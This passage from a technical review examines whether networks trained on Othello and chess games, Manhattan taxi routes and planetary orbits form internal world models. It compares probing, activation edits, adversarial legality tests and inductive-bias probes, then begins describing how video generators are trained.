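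The models did less well when they had to produce two moves in a row. Between 2.8 and 6.2 percent of the results were illegal, far more than would be expected from the single-move error rate if the second move were as easy as the first. Accuracy on single moves therefore overstates how well a model can continue a game from its own output.

Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They took the activations of two models on the same games, fitted a linear transformation from one set to the other, and measured how closely the two sets then matched. The similarity ranged from 69 to 97 percent. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave, but two networks trained on the same games could organise their activations alike because they learned the same statistics about which moves tend to follow which. The models in this comparison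 had trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27 and 38 percent of the time, so what the models shared was not an accurate grasp of the board. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the activations, so their results support the claim that many architectures can learn legal play but add little evidence about whether the models use a representation of the board to choose moves.

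### Chess and an opponent that looks for mistakes

Chess is a harder case, with six kinds of piece and rules about check, castling and promotion. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that networks trained on chess transcripts learn to predict legal moves, without examining how those networks represented the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the Othello methods to a network that read real games one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the board, and when he edited the board in the activations, the network's moves changed to match. He also found that the network estimated the skill of the players, which helps to predict what they will do next. By adding a "skill" direction to the activations, he raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. (Researchers have since found evidence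 of look-ahead in Leela, a much stronger chess network that learned to win games and not just to continue them.)

These studies mostly measured average performance on games like those in training. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a stricter standard. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every possible sequence of legal moves. A single counterexample shows that a network is not sound, so they built opponents that search for one.

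They trained 24 networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, by combining six sets of games with four training methods. Three sets each contained between 500,000 and 10 million random games. The other three came from stronger play: 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The simplest method was the usual one of predicting the next item in the list. A second method trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options, which removes the preference for good moves that a network learns from real games. The other two methods each combined one of these with a linear board probe, trained together with the network.

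The networks did very well on the usual measure, which is how often they choose legal moves in games they have not seen. Those trained on the three largest sets did so 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time, and those trained on the smallest sets did so 94.65 to 96.71 percent of the time.

The most effective opponent plays White and always makes legal moves. For each move a that it could make, it computes

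score(a) = the highest probability the network gives to any illegal reply to a

and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose White has three options, after which the network's likeliest illegal reply would have a probability of 1, 4 or 30 percent. The opponent chooses the third. The network answers with its most probable move, and if that move is legal the game continues. Each test began with ten moves taken from a game in the network's own training set, so that it started on familiar ground.

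This opponent defeated most of the networks in nearly every game. All twelve networks trained on random games failed at least 97 percent of the time. The table compares three that were trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next item.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random legal moves | Failures against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
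| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 11% | about 39% |

The middle row shows that an average can be misleading. A network that is right 99.86 percent of the time makes about one mistake in 700 moves, but the test games against this opponent lasted only about 52 moves, half of them White's.

A network could fail either by playing an illegal move or by wrongly signaling that the game was over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, about half of the failures were of the second kind, and the opponent got it to play an illegal move in 44.5 percent of all its games. Wrongly signaling the end is still a mistake about the position, since it implies that no legal moves remain, but it may reflect how the network learned to mark the end of a list more than its grasp of how pieces move. Most of the other networks failed mainly by playing illegal moves.

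No training game exceeded 150 moves, and many networks that had not failed by then also did so just after that point, especially those that learned to spread their probability evenly. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks do not rely on a board representation independent of the game's length. The architecture may also be partly responsible. When they trained another 24 networks with Llama's design instead of GPT-2's, these could predict legal moves beyond 150, although they too failed more often past that length and were even easier to defeat overall.

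Soundness is a severe test for any player. A person following a chess game from a spoken list of moves, without a board, will sometimes attempt an illegal move despite knowing the rules. One illegal move therefore does not show that a network has no model of the game. The high failure rates show that the errors cluster in certain kinds of position, which an opponent can reach using legal moves.

### Unusual openings

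The network trained on human games seemed to be an exception, surviving about three games in five. It had learned to predict moves that were good as well as legal, and Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it survived because this habit tended to steer the game back towards positions like those in its training data, where it rarely made mistakes.

To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. After 20 such moves, counting both players, the opponent's success rate rose from about 39 percent to 67 percent. It was 79 percent after 40 moves and 86 percent after 60. Even for an opponent that played random moves, the success rate rose from 11 to 50 percent after the longest openings. The rules of chess are the same in a strange position as in a common one, so a network that had learned them in a general form should have been affected much less.

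The result fits the idea that the networks learned many local rules, each reliable in the kind of position it was learned from. It contrasts with the Othello experiments, in which edits to impossible boards worked at least as well as edits to ordinary ones. Two differences may explain the contrast. Othello-GPT learned from random games, so few positions were unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues also reported average errors, whereas Balogh and Jelasity let an opponent search for the worst cases. Training on random games cannot be the whole explanation, because the chess networks trained that way failed as well.

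### Whether the chess networks use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board from their networks, mostly with high accuracy, but concluded that in most of the networks the decoded board plays no causal role in the choice of move. This contradicts Karvonen's findings in chess and the results of the edits in Othello.

They first built an opponent that played whichever legal move made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network chose its moves using the board state that the probe reads, this should have led to many illegal replies. The opponent did lower the probe's accuracy, but against the network trained on 10 million random games it won only 54 percent of the time, less often than an opponent that moved at random.

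More accurate decoded boards did not lead to more legal moves either. On the same set of games, training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 percent to almost 100 percent, but the share of legal moves barely changed, from 99.86 to 99.85 percent. When the board-attacking opponent provoked an illegal move from networks trained on the largest sets, the move would have been legal on the decoded board in only 2 to 19 percent of cases, so the networks were usually playing moves that the decoded board ruled out.

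The most direct evidence comes from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each activation would raise or lower a penalty. Balogh and Jelasity took the activations of the last layer and computed two gradients, one for the penalty on the board probe and one for the penalty on the predicted move. They compared the directions with the formula

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

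where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. In a simplified case with two activations, the board penalty might depend only on the first and the move penalty only on the second. The gradients would then be perpendicular, and a small change that improved the board would leave the predicted move as it was. The averages for the 24 networks lay between 0.966 and 1.000, which corresponds to angles of 88 to 90 degrees. Two directions picked at random among 768 activations would typically be about as close to perpendicular, so the board and the move seem to have almost nothing to do with each other at this point in the network.

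But this point is the last layer, whose activations go straight into the calculation of the next move. By then the network may have already used its representation of the board to choose a move. If so, the board could still be read from the activations, but changing it there would not change the move. The lack of an effect at this layer therefore does not show that the network never used the board.

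The Othello results suggest that a test confined to the last layer could easily miss a causal role that the network's representation of the board plays in earlier layers. Li and colleagues got their best results when they began editing in the fourth of eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. Hazineh and colleagues found that the effect of linear edits depends on the layer and that the network uses the board about halfway through.

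The test with an opponent that attacked the network's representation of the board is inconclusive. The opponent's moves affect every layer, but it chose them by the errors of a probe on the last layer, where the representation can be less accurate than in the middle of the network. In Othello-GPT, for example, the nonlinear probe's error rate rose from 1.7 percent in the seventh layer to 4.6 percent in the eighth. Joint training has the same weakness, because it may put an accurate copy of the board in the last layer without changing the information that earlier layers use in their computations.

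The illegal moves on correctly decoded boards are harder to dismiss. If the last layer contains an accurate board, some earlier layer must have computed most of it, yet the network still chose an illegal move. The fault may then lie in the step from the board to the legal moves. The kinds of mistake also suggest this, since the networks often chose a piece that could not move at that moment, for instance because the king was in check, or broke a more complicated rule such as the one for castling. Balogh and Jelasity note that a wrong board could also produce these mistakes, whereas an attempt to move from an empty square would be a clear sign of a wrong board.

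Balogh and Jelasity's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that the board represented in the last layer has little or no influence on the move, and that the networks do not reliably turn an accurate board into legal play. Testing whether the networks use a board earlier on would require edits to the middle layers, which Balogh and Jelasity did not make. Karvonen did edit a similar network, trained on games from the same source as their largest set, and its moves changed with the board.

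## A network trained on taxi rides through Manhattan

The chess experiments did not settle whether a network that plays illegal moves lacks a good representation of the board or fails to use the one it has. Researchers have taken this question further in a simpler world, the streets of Manhattan. A taxi's state is its current corner and its destination, and the dynamics are a list of which streets lead where. In 2024, one group studied the mistakes of networks trained on taxi routes and concluded that none of them had a coherent map. In September 2026, another group looked inside one of those networks and found a nearly complete map.

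### Good directions and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started with a street map of 4,580 intersections and the endpoints of real taxi rides. Each training example named a starting intersection and a destination, then listed the moves between them as compass directions. One set of examples contained 2.9 million shortest routes, a second contained 31 million routes that would be shortest under various random traffic delays, and a third contained 91 million random walks, which took any available street at each corner. The researchers trained a separate network on each set to predict the next move, and gave none of them the map.

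The networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time between endpoints that did not appear together in their training data. Of the shortest-path network's routes, 97 percent were the shortest possible. The move each network ranked highest was almost always legal. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argued that a high rate of legal moves proves little, using a version of Connect-4 as an example. Two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and they can choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

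Their alternative tests longer continuations. Suppose a taxi heading for the same destination can reach a corner by going north then east, or east then north. Its route to the corner doesn't affect where it can go next, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other, counting a continuation as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1 percent. If the network allowed "north, north, west" after one route but gave "west" only 0.3 percent after the other, the pair failed. They call this a test of compression because a network that passes treats many histories as one state.

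A companion test of distinction takes routes to different corners and checks whether the network allows the moves that are possible from one corner but not the other. Both tests draw on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states of such a system, at least one sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
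|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with random traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The scores depend on the cutoff. When the researchers lowered it from 1 percent to one in a million, the random-walk network passed 99 percent of the compression tests, but it allowed so many moves that its distinction score fell to 11 percent. A cutoff of one in ten thousand gave a better balance, with 79 percent on compression and 97 percent on distinction.

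The Othello network trained on random games passed the tests, scoring 98 percent on compression and at least 99 percent on distinction, while its counterpart trained on championship games scored zero on compression. Large language models did poorly on a version with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible were inconsistent in about four cases out of five.

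To show what the scores meant, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the networks' routes. Their program followed each route along real streets. Where a move matched no real street, the program added one in that direction, ending at whichever nearby corner let it follow the rest of the route furthest. The map from the random-walk network's routes contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers inserted wrong moves into correct routes at the rate the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they ruled out the possibility that the network had the right map and made occasional transcription errors.

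The researchers also tested detours, the problem that rats faced in Tolman's sunburst maze. While a network was producing a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Random replacements at 1 percent of steps cut the shortest-path network's valid routes from 99 to 69 percent. When the researchers forced its lowest-ranked legal move at 10 percent of steps, only 6 percent of its routes were valid, much as we would expect from the driver who memorised the turns. The random-walk network was far more robust. Its routes were still valid 93 percent of the time when the researchers forced its lowest-ranked legal move at half of all steps, though this fell to 51 percent at three quarters of steps.

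MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) simplified these findings for the public, reporting that a model could give near-perfect directions in New York without having formed an accurate internal map.

### Corners and streets in the activations

A driver who attempts an impossible turn may have a bad map, or may have a good map and be wrong about where he is. The control with inserted errors does not distinguish between these explanations, because its errors were isolated mistakes scattered over correct routes, whereas a lost driver makes turns that would be sensible somewhere else.

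Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the original random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations from many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the resulting direction in activation space the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position, they checked which intersection's average was nearest to the current activations. At layer 18, this identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides. The method is so simple that it probably read a position already present in the activations rather than working it out itself.

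They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. Suppose one corner lies just south of the destination and another just west of it, so a taxi should go north from the first and east from the second. With the taxi at the southern corner, the researchers subtracted that corner's feature from the activations at layer 11 and added the western corner's. If the network uses this representation to choose moves, the taxi should now go east. The edit succeeded in more than half of the tested scenes for 94.0 percent of the 4,202 intersections. In a smaller set of 200 scenes, it worked 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the researchers added a random intersection's feature and 0 percent without an edit. The taxi's position can therefore be decoded from the random-walk network, and the network uses it to choose moves. The successful edits were early in the network,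 which fits the suspicion that Balogh and Jelasity missed a causal role for the chess board because they tested only the last layer.

Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests of whether the network represents dynamics (where streets lead) as well as state (the taxi's position). In the first, they inserted an intersection's feature into a neutral set of activations, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's feature grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidates, the intersection whose feature grew most was the correct next one for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 percent. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict where the taxi would end up if it went that way, including directions it did not take. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

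The insertion test is stronger evidence of dynamics than the probes, because the network itself carries out the step from one corner to the next. But the test is less dependable. In two smaller networks trained on the same walks, the correct corner was in the top five for only 40 percent of streets in one and 17.5 percent in the other, although probes read the streets well. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the test as evidence that a network encodes streets, but don't treat failure as evidence against this.

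Besides a map and the taxi's position, the network has what the researchers call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that together represent the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing and let the taxi take up to 12 moves, the taxi typically ended up within about 18 degrees of that bearing. When they removed the compass, more than 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent.

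The network tracks the taxi's position mostly by updating earlier estimates. On rides of about 30 moves, removing its record of past positions reduced the accuracy of its current estimate from 99.8 to 14.8 percent, while removing the features of the past moves had almost no effect. Keeping only the most recent past position gave 60 percent accuracy, and keeping the last six gave 92 percent. Othello-GPT, by contrast, gathers information from moves throughout the game.

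### How the wrong corner takes over

The network has more than 4,500 features in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Instead they overlap, which researchers call superposition. They are packed more tightly than necessary. Ninety percent of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

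This overlap is harmless while the position signal is strong. The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so a signal of strength 500 for the true corner also produces a reading of about 335 for the corner with the most similar feature. The wrong corner can get the higher reading only if noise favours it by more than 165. If the true signal drops to 200, the wrong corner's reading is about 134, and noise only has to favour it by more than about 66.

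The packing follows a pattern that limits the damage. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exact set of legal moves and found that 91 percent of features were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. They call this affordance packing, because an affordance is something a situation allows one to do. If the network confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and its record of recent positions can then correct the mistake. (A 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and others, which also covers planetary orbits, takes a more critical view of grouping states by their legal next moves.)

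Illegal moves are concentrated where the position signal weakens most. The random walks used in training typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map typically had to cover 32. The network learned from walks that wander, so it wanders too, and it can be 60 moves into a ride with 20 or more still to go. Such moments made up 0.1 percent of ordinary random walks and 5.4 percent of the longer rides, but when a longer ride ended in an illegal move, it did so at one of these moments 57 percent of the time.

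In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest signal was for a wrong corner similar to the right one. In another 29 percent, the signal for the right corner was so weak that the strongest signal was for a corner with little resemblance to it. In 24 percent, the right corner still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other corners added enough support for an illegal move. This last group may help explain why the chess networks played illegal moves on correctly decoded boards, though nobody has looked for the same mechanism there. Most of the remaining illegal moves came on rides where a signal to give up had appeared alongside a noisy position.

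To check that interference caused the errors, the researchers cleared the noise from the position signal just before an illegal move. This removed between 63 and 90 percent of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure, and random edits of the same size did much less. They then repeated the behavioural tests while adding the feature of the taxi's true position after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. With the lowest-ranked legal move forced at three quarters of steps, the share of rides that reached their goal rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. (The original 51 percent on this test had a standard error of 5 points.)

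For these repairs, the experimenters had to work out the taxi's true position and supply it to the network, which cannot do this for itself. The repairs show that the network's map is good enough to use when the position is right, which supports the diagnosis that the network loses track of its position. But more than a quarter of the detour rides failed even with this help. Interference may explain the illegal moves without explaining every failure to arrive.

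The compression score also rose, from 52 to 69 percent, but Beckmann and colleagues found that this score also depends on mistakes the network makes after locating the taxis. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network placed both taxis at the correct shared corner, but 94 pairs still failed because of mistakes later in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 98 to 17 percent.

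This is less surprising given how many moves each test involves. Continuations towards distant goals often ran to about 80 moves, so 30 of them contain 2,400 moves, and every one must clear the cutoff. If each did so independently with a probability of 99.97 percent, a pair would still fail more than half the time. Vafa and colleagues had reported that the random-walk network scored 100 percent when they compared only single next moves. They therefore argued for longer continuations, which do reveal differences that comparing single moves can miss. But longer continuations also give the network more chances to lose track of its position after the corner under test.

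### The networks that learned from shortest paths

None of this rescues the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to all three, and the contrast is large:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with random traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
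| Next corners read by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides that reach the goal despite forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The decoding figures are low partly because of the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the method based on averages. Vafa and colleagues' probe had reached 91 percent. The network evidently retains enough information to recover where the taxi is, at least on ordinary routes. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5 percent of cases, compared with 35.5 percent for edits based on averages. Both rates are far below the random-walk network's, so the shortest-path network does not use the position well, even though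 a probe can decode it. Both shortest-path networks do have a working goal compass, and much of their skill may consist of this sense of direction combined with familiarity with common routes.

After a random walk reaches a corner, any street may come next, so good predictions require knowing all the exits. A shortest route takes only the street that leads efficiently to its destination, so a network can predict it without learning where the others lead. The amount of training is a less likely explanation for the networks' different results. The shortest-path network had far less data, but the network trained with random traffic processed about 8.4 billion items, counting repeats, and the random-walk network only 4.7 billion. The Othello results in the same 2024 paper also favor the first explanation, since random games produced a coherent network and expert games did not.

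A smaller experiment compares exploration and route-finding more directly. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same design on four-by-four grids. The places in every grid had new, arbitrary names, so a network had to infer the layout from the moves it had just read. One network predicted the next step of random walks. Others read a walk through the grid and then produced the shortest path between two places.

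In the random-walk network, a place's coordinates were linearly decodable by the eighth of 12 layers. The researchers erased the activations for past directions at different depths while the network was completing loops of four to 12 steps. Erasing them in the early layers ruined its performance, but the network still completed every loop when they were erased from layer 8 onwards. The shortest-path networks depended on the directions throughout. One of them was perfect on its usual task but solved only 3.6 percent of paths between opposite edges of a five-by-five grid. Further training on random walks improved its performance on larger grids, but it still depended on past directions.

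The networks in this comparison differed in their tasks as well as their routes, so the result does not isolate the effect of exploration. But it suggests that a habit learned from efficient routes can persist after the training data changes. The random-walk network's last layers also grouped places by their available moves, much as the Manhattan network did.

Some researchers are trying to get better maps by changing the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the Manhattan random walks to predict the next move and, through a small added component, its own next final activations. The component is a separate model of how the network's internal state changes, but the network can choose moves without it after training. Beckmann and colleagues tested this network and found that its street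 probes were right 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for a network of the same size trained in the ordinary way. Its detour success rate was 78.5 percent, only about one percentage point higher than the other network's.

Both of these smaller networks handled detours better than the original large one and lost their position less often, even though the large one did best on the position edit. The smaller networks had also trained on about six times as many items, so their size may have had nothing to do with the difference.

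### What remains of the 2024 conclusion

The random-walk network could have produced its incoherent routes with a good map and a poor sense of position, so it was a mistake to infer from them that its map was incoherent. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's behaviour was incoherent, and their formal definition concerns behaviour. Under that definition, a network recovers a world if it allows exactly the sequences of moves that are possible there. The random-walk network does not meet that standard, whatever its activations contain.

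The two groups are therefore partly describing different properties. Reconstructing a map from routes tests whether the policy encodes the street plan, which ought to be the easiest test for a network with a map to pass. The random-walk network has a map that can be decoded and that affects its moves, yet an observer who assumed that every move followed a real street would draw streets that do not exist. An observer who knew when the network was lost could discard the moves it made then and draw a much better map.

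Several of the 2024 findings still hold. A high rate of legal moves is poor evidence of a world model, and a network can give excellent directions while coping badly with detours. The conclusion about the map also holds for the networks trained on shortest paths, and evidence from inside those networks now supports it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), written before the new analysis, describes the original study as showing that networks trained on the taxi rides frequently fail to encode the global structure of the streets. That summary is still fair for networks trained on shortest paths, but no longer for those trained on random walks.

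Interference is also a less certain explanation for errors on ordinary journeys. Vafa and colleagues found impossible streets even when they drew the endpoints from the training distribution, where more than 95 percent of routes were valid. Beckmann and colleagues concentrated on long rides and forced detours, so the rarer errors on familiar routes may have other causes. As of early October 2026, only weeks after their paper was published, nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication. Their code and networks are public, so other groups can check the edits.

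Beckmann and colleagues argue that asking whether a network has a world model hides differences like these. They would rather study "world modeling" as several capacities: representing places and the connections between them, tracking one's position, knowing which moves are legal, and choosing moves that lead to the goal. They also argue that the random-walk network meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, since its internal structure corresponds to the streets and the network uses it.

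A network can learn which moves are legal at an intersection well before it can reliably tell intersections apart. The researchers trained a smaller random-walk network and examined it along the way. After 3,000 of its 300,000 training steps, it could give the exact set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections, but the researchers could decode only 22 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

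## Planetary orbits and generated video: whether accurate prediction means the laws were learned

The Manhattan network had a good map that its mistakes concealed. Planetary orbits raise the opposite worry, because a network can predict them almost perfectly and still lack the law that produces them. Astronomers were once in that position. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and his rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But they covered only orbits. Isaac Newton later proposed a law for the force between any two bodies:

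F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses, the tides and the path of a cannonball all follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. Kepler's rules and Newton's law predict nearly the same position for Mars next spring, but only Newton's law gives the sun's pull on Mars, or how the orbit would change if the sun lost half its mass.

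### Forces from a network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter network on ten million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, so that the network could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

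On solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. A planet moves little in a week, so a rule that simply repeats its last position also does well on this measure. However, the network's squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of that rule's.

To test whether the network had also learned Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they trained its existing weights further on a new task. They gave it the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1 percent of the points and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. A simple comparison method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar labelled cases, predicted the forces well.

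They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. The program could combine masses and distance through sums, products, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. The researchers ran it on five random samples of systems, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's answers (F is proportional to) |
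|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for the comparison method. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the answers of one fine-tuned network, and the search returns its best formula whether or not the data follow any law, so the answers may not have followed a compact law.

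The test also required the planet's mass, m₂, to calculate the force. A light planet's path depends on the sun's mass but hardly at all on its own, so a network given only the path cannot work out m₂. The comparison method had the masses as input. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, and two other experiments largely avoid it. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the planet's mass from the calculation, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The network's predictions gave a force proportional to m₁ / exp(r), which is also wrong.

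Three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the task. Each received a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt did not explain that the numbers were forces. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so the result suggests a model may fail to apply a law it can state when the prompt doesn't name it.

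### The inductive bias probe

The force test is a special case of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Such a probe tests how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task, rather than reading its activations as the probes described so far do.

A few examples never determine a rule, so every learner must favour some rules over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. A physicist who measures a new property of a planet a few times will guess that it depends on the state of the system, meaning its masses, positions and velocities. If a network has learned the same world model, it should also use that state to generalise from a few examples of a new task.

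The simplest case is a walk along a line of five positions. The walker starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay. The researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position, fine-tune the network on 100 walks labelled by where they end, and check its answers on other walks. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so a network that extends the task by position should give them the same label. The researchers repeat this with 100 datasets and compute two scores:

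- Respecting state: how consistently the network gives the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state: how consistently it gives different answers, across the datasets, to inputs that lead to different states.

On both scales, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that output 1 for every input would score perfectly on respecting state but would not distinguish any states.

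The transformer, the type of network used for orbits, scored 0.48 for respecting positions on the line and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although its top prediction for the next step was always legal. On Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, respectively. For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

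Vafa and colleagues then asked what the networks were tracking if not the full state. On the line, the three middle positions allow the same steps, while each end rules one out. Different Othello boards can likewise allow the same moves. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four types of network also tended to score lower when the moves matched. Networks fine-tuned to write out the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. The networks had therefore learned, in part, to group states by the next steps they allow.

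Such grouping doesn't necessarily mean that a network has merged the states. In the Manhattan network, corners with the same exits had similar features, but researchers could tell almost all of them apart. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may group states with similar features even when the network distinguishes them.

The probe also evidently misses a good deal of what a network learns about the board in training. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the board test, at least as well as the trained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to report which player had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6 percent of the time and the other 75.4 percent. The trained networks with better probe scores did tend to do better on such tasks, but there were only five trained networks.

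### Whether fine-tuning missed the law

A network might compute forces in its middle layers, but in a form that brief fine-tuning fails to connect to the new task. The Manhattan network's hidden map makes this a serious objection.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the internal representations of the original orbit network. It represents each of the 7,000 bins with a list of 768 numbers, and it has to learn from scratch which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on these lists recovered about 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. In the probe's reconstruction, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate positions cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out forces.

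That argument applies only to the first step of the network's computation. The network predicts the next position far more precisely than such a blurred map would allow, so it must recover finer distinctions somewhere, perhaps in a form a linear probe cannot detect. Liu and colleagues did not search its later layers for force, so they have not fully answered the objection.

Liu and colleagues' own networks provide better evidence. They trained these on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered 99.8 percent of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90 percent of the variation in force. With two positions, the probes recovered about 90 percent for the ellipse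 and 99.9 percent for force. The researchers called the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

The short-memory result is partly built into the task. For small time steps Δt, Newtonian motion satisfies

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. Anyone who can predict the next position from the last two can recover a by subtraction. A network that does this well has therefore all but computed the force, and it is no great surprise that a probe can find it. Nor did the researchers edit either quantity, so they showed that force and ellipse are decodable without showing that the networks use them.

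The Keplerian networks also predicted better over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. Training for accuracy alone therefore did not favour Newton's law. The original orbit network had access to hundreds of past positions, so computing forces was probably largely unnecessary. Fine-tuning probably failed because the network had not learned a force law that it could use.

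### How video generators learn

Researchers had to search for a model inside the orbit, board-game and taxi networks, which were trained to continue sequences. A video generator is a separate model by design, because its whole task is to produce what a scene will look like next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate that OpenAI's generator Sora started over whether such systems are genuine world models. Interactive simulators such as Google DeepMind's Genie also let a user or an agent act inside the generated scene.

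Many current generators learn by removing noise. An encoder first compresses a training clip into a smaller array of numbers, z. The training program mixes this array with random noise ε:

z_σ = (1 − σ) z + σε

σ sets the mixture, from the clean clip at 0 to pure noise at 1. The network receives the mixture, together with information such as a text prompt, a first frame or a series of actions, and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and moves in small steps in the opposite direction, using a new prediction from the network at each step. Training penalizes only the error in the predicted direction. The penalty has no term for gravity or momentum, so the network learns about them only if that helps it remove noise.

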